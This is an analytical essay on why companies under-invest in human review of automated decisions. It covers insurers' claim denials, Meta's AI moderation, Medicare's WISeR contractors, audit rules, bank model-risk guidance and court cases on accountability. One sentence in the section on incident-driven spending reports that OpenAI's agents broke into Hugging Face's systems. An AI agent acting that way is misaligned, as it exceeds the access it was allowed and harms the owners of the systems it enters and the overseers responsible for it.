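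A shortage of skilled reviewers is a separate problem from companies not bearing all the harm their systems cause. Even a company that bore all the harm would be right to skip a review that cost $4 and averted $3 of harm. Liability can increase companies' demand for reviewers without increasing the supply of trained ones. Catalini and colleagues therefore want public investment in people's skills and in tools for checking agents, as well as liability rules that make companies bear the rare, very large losses.

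Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, and its least secure assumption is that verification stays slow. The Swedish breast-screening trial and the study of debt cases both suggest that AI can reduce the human work of checking. Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems can miss the same errors. But in both studies people still looked at every case.

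### Cigna: denials that would not have paid for a review

Before Cigna built its PXDX list, patients benefited from the cost of denying small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse usually screened the claim and a medical director then reviewed it. Paying a small claim was cheaper. Alan Muney, whose team created the list, said insurers don't want to spend more on reviewing a claim than on paying it.

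When Cigna added the nerve test to the list, officials expected to save about $135 per denial. If an ordinary review had cost $200, the low end of what the executives described, Cigna would have lost money by denying the claims, so the denials were profitable only because nobody had to open the files.

Cigna had been paying these claims without review. When it began refusing them, it didn't add the review that a refusal normally gets, so it isn't quite right to say that it cut review.

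Properly reviewing all the PXDX denials would have been expensive. Cigna's doctors signed the 300,000 denials in roughly 100 hours, but spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), the review would have cost $3.75 million, or $12.50 per denial.

Whether those reviews would have been worth $12.50 depends on how often the denials were wrong. Suppose a wrong denial leaves a patient with a $300 bill and a doctor who reads the file catches 60% of wrong denials. The reviews then prevent more harm than they cost if at least 7% of the denials are wrong. ProPublica didn't report an error rate, so its figures can't show whether the reviews would have been worth the money, but they do show that Cigna had little reason to find out.

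An insurer has a worse incentive than the company in the four-dollar example, because it keeps the $300 if a patient doesn't appeal a wrong denial. If 5% of patients appeal, as Cigna expected, and all of them win, the insurer saves an average of $285 on each wrong denial. When a reviewer catches one, the insurer loses that saving as well as the $12.50. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PXDX, described the reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Where an employer funds the plan itself, the employer keeps the money and the insurer gains only indirectly, by offering cheaper plans.

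Cigna rejects this account. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system can't stop anyone from getting care because the reviews happen after treatment. Muney said the list was meant to catch care that Cigna considered unneeded or even harmful, and that everyone benefits when costs fall. Howrigon replied that Cigna had been paying all these claims before.

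Cigna's time pressure extended beyond cheap tests. According to a later ProPublica story, the company's internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Medical directors complained that they couldn't do the cases properly in four minutes. These doctors had individual cases to consider, but the times suggest that the company also watched the cost of its more serious reviews.

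The patients who sued Cigna in California in 2023 accused it of denying claims in bulk when state law required it to review each one, according to Healthcare Dive. Cigna answered that PXDX was a standard review similar to those of other insurers. That may be true, since Muney said his group had built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, but it doesn't address whether Cigna reviewed each claim. In its 2025 ruling, the court let part of the case continue but didn't decide whether the denials were lawful.

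### UnitedHealth: a target that discouraged disagreement

A company can also save on supervision without removing anyone by giving its reviewers a reason to agree with the software. In 2020, UnitedHealth paid more than $1 billion for naviHealth, whose program nH Predict forecasts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast.

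For a patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who thought someone needed three more days would have to miss it to say so. If it applied to her average, she could extend one patient's stay and still meet the target only by shortening others. Either version would weaken the employee's "fitting intentions", as Sterz and colleagues call them, even if she had the patient's file, enough time and full authority.

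UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, said that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. This account and STAT's report could both be true, because staff targets can make it hard to depart from a forecast that is officially advisory.

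Former patients and heirs of patients with UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their claim that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. They also allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

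Those two rates are the plaintiffs' allegations, and even if accurate, they would be very weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. The alleged appeal rate is far below the 11.5% that KFF found for prior authorisation denials across Medicare Advantage in 2024. If more patients appealed than the plaintiffs allege, UnitedHealth would have had to pay for more of its errors.

The case has moved slowly towards disclosure of the documents that could settle such questions. UnitedHealth asked to limit the initial exchange of evidence, but the judge refused. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over an "expansive" set of documents about its claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September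 to disclose expert evidence for class certification, when a judge decides whether they may sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

In August the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on the rule that courts don't second-guess prices a company has filed with a regulator. The dispute matters for the company's incentive to review decisions because the plaintiffs measure part of the damages by how much members overpaid for their insurance, given the alleged misconduct (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Everyone in the class would have a claim to that money, including people who never appealed a denial, so an award could make the company pay for errors that appeals never reveal.

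### Meta: fewer moderators and a claim of better accuracy

Of these companies, Meta has the strongest argument that it is removing people because software does the job better. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules on Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside vendors. It promised to introduce each system only after it consistently outperformed current methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

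Meta also said that in early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. It said other systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

According to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's moderation requests by the summer. The newspaper also reported that Meta wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited quality instead. An employee said there wasn't enough oversight for such a rapid change.

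On 25 November, the *Guardian* published further accounts from employees, who described "skeleton teams" and software that removes legitimate posts because it misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that the *Guardian* reported some teams have two thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24, instead says that the cuts were half or two thirds. Both versions imply that some teams have lost about half their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

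Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules, and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal. If the tests are sound and cover the content on which Meta has replaced people, the results are a good reason for the change, regardless of how much money it saves.

But Meta's figure and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. The invented example below shows how an average can improve while users of smaller languages get much worse service.

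| | Share of posts | Human error rate | AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Other languages | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The software's error rate is 13% lower than people's overall but 50% higher in the smaller languages. If the software examines ten times as many posts as people did, it still makes almost nine times as many mistakes overall, and a smaller staff has to handle the appeals.

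The comparison also depends on which reviewers Meta tested the software against. Harrison Dupré writes that Meta outsourced moderation to Kenya to save money and that its contractor there became notorious for mistreating low-paid staff. Software that beats such reviewers by 13% might not beat well-paid ones with enough time. Because Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions, the software may also have learned some of their mistakes.

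Publishing the test results by language and type of content would answer much of this. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked for results across cultures and conflict zones soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they also acknowledge that the change could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in smaller languages and spare reviewers some of the most disturbing material, a benefit that no measure of accuracy would capture.

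There is little evidence from outside the companies. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24. The rate rose about sixfold, but this may partly reflect more reports reaching the group or more political conflict, and not every takedown is necessarily a mistake.

Meta's wider plans show that it was trying to save money at the time. The Standard's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. It laid off 10% of its employees in May and cancelled a second round planned for November. Meta confirmed that the project was partly meant to cut costs, but declined to name the units involved. The investigation therefore doesn't show why Meta replaced its moderators, and a company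 can want both lower costs and fewer mistakes.

### WISeR: contractors who earn more when they refuse care

In the United States, the government has created an incentive to refuse care. On 1 January 2026 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI and similar technology to decide on prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare, which had made little use of prior authorisation before. DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS chose six technology companies that had done this work for other insurers, and that each covers one state.

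Waste is a real problem for CMS, which cites an estimate that it accounts for a quarter of health spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* shows that annual Medicare spending on skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma. Differences in patients' health are unlikely to explain all of that variation.

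The difficulty is that the companies receive a percentage of the savings from requests that don't end in a paid claim, according to the terms quoted in *Is WISeR Wise?* by the consulting firm PYA. A refusal doesn't count toward those savings if the company approves a resubmitted request or the patient wins an appeal. PYA compares the arrangement with that of Medicare's recovery auditors, the "bounty hunters" who keep a share of the payments they recover from providers.

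Suppose a company earns 10% of the savings (an invented figure), so that refusing a $1,000 service brings in $100. If the refusal is wrong and the patient appeals successfully, the company earns nothing. But if only 11.5% of patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, it still earns an average of at least $88.50 from each wrong refusal. If a reviewer catches the mistake, the company loses that money and also has to pay for the reviewer's time.

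CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, as Parsons Behle & Latimer's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse* explains. The law firm still sees a risk that the companies will refuse necessary care. Cigna's doctors also approved every PXDX denial, so this rule protects patients only if the clinicians read the files and have no stake in the result.

The second protection is that CMS adjusts each company's payment for accuracy and timeliness, which directly affects the incentive. In the invented example, the company earns $100,000 from 1,000 correct refusals and about $4,400 more from 50 wrong ones. To make those 50 unprofitable, the adjustment would have to reduce the total payment by more than 4.2%.

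CMS also has to find the wrong refusals before it can penalise companies for them. If it counted only successful appeals, it would find about six of the 50. If companies knew that specialists would recheck a random sample of their refusals, they would have a reason to pay for careful clinicians.

### Spending that follows an incident

There is some evidence from AI developers that companies do not always economise on safety. In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after incidents. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

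Both decisions were expensive. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year (an invented figure), moving 150 of them off new products diverts $60 million of work a year. A company that pauses training falls behind competitors that continue. But neither decision is quite the same as hiring supervisors. A security engineer may spend the day repairing servers, and a pause is closer to reducing the amount of work until the available people can supervise it. Few of the companies discussed so far seem to have considered that option.

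Both companies also acted after something had gone wrong, as Uber did when it put a second person back in its test cars after Elaine Herzberg's death. The incentive argument predicts this, because pressure from journalists, regulators and worried customers after an incident makes the company bear a larger share of the harm.

A more charitable explanation is that a company also learns from an incident that its systems are more dangerous than it thought. If the company in the four-dollar example learned that its errors did $8,000 of harm instead of $2,000, its 2% share of the harm averted would rise from $1.20 to $4.80. It would start paying for reviews without anyone making it bear a larger share. A pause can also prevent harm if the company fixes the fault before it trains or releases the next model.

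Near misses would help to separate these explanations. When a company's own staff catch a dangerous failure that no outsider hears about, the company will probably respond if it is learning about risk, but not if it responds only to public pressure. Outsiders rarely know about such failures, so they mostly see incidents that would prompt both kinds of company to respond.

### Telling cost-cutting from the removal of useless review

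Saving money on supervision isn't wrong in itself. The software company that He and colleagues studied sharply reduced human review of its code without a sudden drop in quality. If reviewers catch nothing, dismissing them doesn't harm customers. A useful way to judge a cut is to ask whether the company would still have made it if it had to pay for the errors. The answer depends on what the reviewers were catching.

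When a company removes human review, it can test whether the review was worth its cost by keeping it for a random group of cases. Independent specialists then decide a sample of cases from each group again. Suppose they check 1,500 decisions from each group and find that 2% are wrong with review and 5% without. If each error costs $2,000, a review is worth about $60, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $34 to $86. A review that costs $4 is then clearly worth keeping, and a company that drops it saves money by leaving other people to bear the cost of the errors.

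It is much harder to show in this way that a review is useless. The company would have to establish that the difference in error rates is below 0.2 percentage points, the level at which a review prevents enough harm to cover its $4 cost. Even if the reviewers caught nothing, that would take about 91,000 decisions in each group. Specialists would have to decide all 182,000 cases again, and few companies would pay for that to save $4 per review.

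A company can test its reviewers more cheaply by planting errors. If 5% of decisions contain errors and each error causes $2,000 of harm, reviewers have to catch at least 4% of errors to justify their cost. If the company plants 100 realistic errors and the reviewers catch none, it can be 95% confident that they catch less than about 3% of similar errors. That is below the 4% threshold, so the company would have fairly good grounds to stop the review.

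However, a company could give reviewers too little time, show that they catch nothing and then abolish the review. Cigna's doctors would almost certainly have failed such a test at 1.2 seconds per denial, and patients would have lost very little protection if the company had stopped requiring the doctors' signatures. But that wouldn't show that a doctor with the file and five minutes is useless. A company should therefore test a properly resourced review alongside its existing one. Meta's comparison has the same weakness if the reviewers it tested were badly paid and hurried.

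When outsiders have no test results, they can also look at which reviews a company cuts. An insurer that cuts review because it is ineffective should cut it wherever reviewers catch few errors, whether those errors are wrong payments or wrong denials. If it still carefully checks claims it might overpay but stops checking denials, saving money is the likelier explanation. The same comparison would work for a bank that investigates every suspicious refund but lets software freeze customers' accounts without human review.

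## Who answers when supervision fails

When an insurer stops checking its denials, people well above the reviewer have made that choice. A manager set the caseload, an executive approved the budget, and another company may have written the software. After a wrong denial, each of them can blame one of the others.

### Roles inside the company

A system owner is a manager the company makes responsible for one automated system. The title is useful only if the owner can change the system's rules, hire reviewers for it and switch it off. Suppose an insurer's system owner learns that outside doctors keep reversing denials of one blood test, but the rule behind those denials stays in place for a year. If she could have corrected the rule, it is fair to ask why she didn't. But she may have needed the IT department to change the rule and the finance department to pay for reviewers. If neither department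 has to answer for wrong denials, then even with a named owner, the departments that could fix the problem are not accountable for it.

A chief AI officer works across the whole company, for instance deciding which systems need human review and keeping a list of who owns each one. Some companies also assign AI oversight to a board committee. Directors can replace the executives, but they know only what they are told. If a quarterly slide shows that reviewers agree with the software 99.9% of the time, directors could easily take it as good news, though it may mean that reviewers are approving decisions without checking them.

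Banks and other large companies often sort their staff into "three lines", a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body.

| Line | Who | Work on an automated claims system |
|---|---|---|
| First | Operating staff, including the system owner and reviewers | Run the system, review cases, correct errors |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Set limits, test the system, challenge the owner |
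| Third | Internal audit | Check whether the other two lines do their jobs and report to the board |

Having three lines of defence can make each one less careful. Reviewers may pass a doubtful case because the risk department has tested the software, while the risk department may tolerate a weak model because it expects reviewers to catch the mistakes. If internal audit checks only that both have signed off, all three have approved a system that nobody examined properly.

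Naming a person as responsible has more effect when someone outside the company can punish that person. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The bank's move to a new computer system in 2018 had left many customers unable to use their accounts, and the regulator found that he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. An executive whose bank buys a credit-scoring system from a vendor is in much the same position, although the TSB case didn't involve automated decisions.

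In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. If an insurer's directors never asked about its claims software, they might face a similar suit, but any damages would go to the company, not to patients.

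### How many companies have someone in charge

In Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a survey of 801 decision-makers, 60% said their company had a chief AI officer or a similar role, 31% said it planned to create one and 7% said it had no such plan. So 38% of companies lacked the role, but some of them may have made another executive responsible for AI. The survey question was narrower than the claim in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, which cites the Wharton business school as finding that a third of enterprises have no individual who is accountable for AI.

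GBK Collective is a marketing consultancy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025*, the respondents held senior posts at firms with over 1,000 employees and annual revenue of $50 million or more, so the survey doesn't cover small businesses.

The 60% may also overstate how often one person is in charge. Only 26% of respondents named a specific executive when asked who was responsible for their company's generative AI strategy. Another 61% named an existing team, either the IT leadership or the executive leadership. The answers also differed by company size.

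| Annual revenue | $50 million to $250 million | $250 million to $2 billion | $2 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a chief AI officer or similar | 70% | 61% | 46% |
| Has a policy on accountability and governance | 31% | 38% | 41% |
| Has a policy on monitoring and auditing AI outputs | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| Has a policy on human oversight | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The largest companies were the least likely to have a chief AI officer but the most likely to have policies on accountability and auditing. Job titles are therefore poor evidence of whether a company checks its systems, though a written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

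ITPro also cites a 2025 survey by Asana, which sells software for managing work. A third of the 2,025 American and British office workers surveyed did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. This may matter more than the missing title, because a reviewer who notices the software repeating a mistake can correct the case in front of her, but the rule will stay wrong unless she can find the person who can change it.

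### What banks have to do

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, which gave American banks detailed guidance on who should check a statistical model. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

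The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. Before a bank uses a model, people should normally validate it by examining whether its design makes sense and comparing its outputs with what happened. The bank then monitors the results, because a model built on last year's customers may fail on this year's. It also keeps an inventory of its models and names the people responsible at each stage, watching for conflicts of interest between those who build a model and those who validate it. Where internal audit is involved, it generally checks whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeating it.

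The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise and independence to judge a model objectively and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. An analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't persuade anyone to fix it has expertise and independence but lacks standing. Sterz and colleagues ask for much the same qualities in a supervisor, but effective challenge requires them of people who question the whole model.

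A bank still has these duties when it buys a model from a vendor. The vendor may refuse to reveal its code, but the bank can still compare the model's predictions with the outcomes. However, it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, just as an employer never learns how rejected job applicants would have performed.

#### What the new guidance leaves out

A bank that ignores SR 26-2 won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The 2011 guidance had no force of law either, but examiners long treated it as if it did, according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*. The law firm describes the new wording as a deliberate departure from that practice. The agencies also place less weight on strict organisational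 independence and more on the quality of the review, according to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*. That gives small teams some freedom, but it also makes it easier for a bank to let the builders' close colleagues check its models.

The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agents, as well as software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind them. A bank's equivalent of Cigna's PXDX list would probably be excluded as fixed-rule software, however many customers it affected. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

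On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners reviewing generative AI and agents. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may consider who is accountable for a system and whether its reviewers have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action. The OCC warns that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains that a person who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as oversight.

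The OCC ranks systems by what they can do and how much harm a mistake would cause. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that helps staff draft memos. A bank generally remains accountable for a system it outsources.

The November framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner can ask who is accountable for a payment agent and how many approvals each reviewer handles a day, but a poor answer doesn't violate the framework. The examiner would have to connect that answer to an existing law or an unsafe practice.

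### An audit from inside

Internal auditors can see drafts, code and test results that outsiders can't. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) designed a procedure for using that access before a system is deployed. It borrows from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers have to document how a product might fail. For a hypothetical tool that ranks job applicants, the procedure's five stages would run roughly as follows.

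1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the tool is for, which of the company's principles apply and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part and who will use it, and interview them.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents the team should have produced, including descriptions of the training data and of the model's known limits. A missing document is itself a finding.
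4. **Testing.** They try to make the tool fail, for instance with CVs that have unusual career breaks, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, and the company decides what to fix or whether to abandon the tool. The auditors file the history of these decisions.

If a rejected applicant later shows that the tool penalises career breaks, an investigator can use that file to find out whether anyone knew and who decided to launch anyway. Without it, the investigator would have to rely on people's memories of meetings held three years earlier.

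Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and blind spots. The company can also keep a bad report secret. Their audit procedure therefore works best if the auditors report to someone who can stop the launch and who doesn't earn a bonus for launching on time. The paper proposes the procedure and illustrates it with an invented example, so it doesn't show that companies using the procedure cause less harm.

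### New York's attempt to require outside audits

A company can ignore its own auditors more easily than a public report it is legally required to commission. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

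The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If hiring software advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144, however, only requires the employer to publish the ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

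The ratio also doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules don't specify whether the auditor must examine the software alone or the whole process around it. An employer can therefore have a valid audit that doesn't show whether its recruiters ever disagree with the ranking.

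#### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover software only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiter formally makes the choice can decide that the law doesn't apply and publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that uses no software or one that is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

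The rule gives employers a reason to add a token reviewer, because the law may not cover the software if a person nominally weighs its score against other factors. The British regulator is stricter because it asks whether the reviewer really considered each candidate.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have stopped using the software or decided that the law didn't cover them. Because employers chose whether to publish their audits, nobody can use the published ones to estimate how biased hiring software is.

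#### One violation or 17

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller's auditors examined that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called it "ineffective" because the department handled complaints poorly and reviewed employers' compliance inaccurately. The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, where the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

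Nobody has proved these potential violations. A full year of violations could cost an employer daily fines totaling up to $546,500. If the chance of getting caught were one in 17, the expected cost would be at most about $32,000. An employer that feared a bad audit result might well take that risk. In 13 recommendations, the auditors pushed the department to look for violations itself.

### Promises from AI developers

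Most of the outside scrutiny that AI developers have accepted in 2026 is voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company can see failures before a product launch and talk to the engineers who found them. The value of this access depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission.

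On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. Like the evaluator pledges, it gives a customer no claim if a company changes its mind. Both also apply to the companies that build the most advanced models, not to companies that use them, such as an insurer processing claims.

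Any system of outside audits also needs a way to deal with bad auditors. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems under state law to enrol with a state agency, where the public could report misconduct. This register would not require any company to hire an auditor. Local Law 144 is the only one of these audit measures that already requires companies to commission an outside audit and fines those that don't.

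### What courts have decided

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages.

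Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also held that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how little a company gains by arguing that the software it provides to customers is independent.

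#### When the vendor made the selection

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected for every one. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let most of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it.

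According to Mobley's complaint, the software took part in deciding which applicants advanced, rather than only applying the employers' criteria. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which an employer may use to sort applicants while still making the choice itself. She also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly built software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. If that vendor weren't an agent, she reasoned, the law would hold no one liable for intentional discrimination, because the employer wouldn't know about it.

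In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join an age discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers control their hiring decisions. Neither ruling decided whether the software was biased, but they establish that, at least in this court, a vendor can't end such a case early by saying that the employer was formally in charge. Federal law against discrimination also applies to the employers, whatever software they use.

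#### When the reviewer was a formality

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company said these decisions weren't solely automated because employees in its risk team had reviewed the flagged activity.

Uber hadn't shown the court what qualifications or knowledge the reviewing employees had, or that they had any real influence on the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the deactivation. The judges concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions applied. In the Ola case, they applied the same rules to software that assigned rides and imposed deductions on drivers' earnings.

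The drivers won a right to information about how the companies had made the decisions, which they could use to dispute those decisions. The more important point for other companies is that if they rely on their reviewers, they have to show what those reviewers did. Naming a team isn't enough, and a log of approvals that took two seconds each would probably hurt a company's case.

The three cases concern different laws in three countries, and only Moffatt ended in an order to pay damages, but the defences had a similar purpose. Air Canada pointed to its software, Workday to its customers and Uber to its employees. In each case the court looked at who had actually shaped the decision.

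### Who pays under the new liability laws

California has written part of the reasoning in Moffatt into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself against a claim for damages by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, and the company can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

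A company could blame a reviewer when supervision fails. In civil law, this usually doesn't help if the reviewer is an employee, because employers generally have to pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work. Blaming a reviewer who works for an outside contractor may help more, and many companies outsource this work.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product is defective if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Like the Platform Work Directive, it depends on national laws, which governments had to pass by 9 December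 2026.

Under one provision, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a medical device recommends a dangerous dose and a tired nurse approves it, the manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the nurse.

The directive leaves out many of the decisions discussed in earlier sections because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It does not help a rejected job applicant or a courier who loses her account. It also applies mainly to manufacturers. A company that uses the software is liable only in certain cases, such as when it has substantially modified the product. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue for harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People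 with such claims must rely on national law, data protection rules and laws against discrimination.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. If an insurer charges a company more because its reviewers have ten seconds per case, the company has a reason to hire more reviewers before anyone sues. This works only if insurers offer the coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose policy wording many American insurers use, has offered insurers standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

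*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. The report found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. Few companies used generative AI in 2021, so this growth probably started from a small number.

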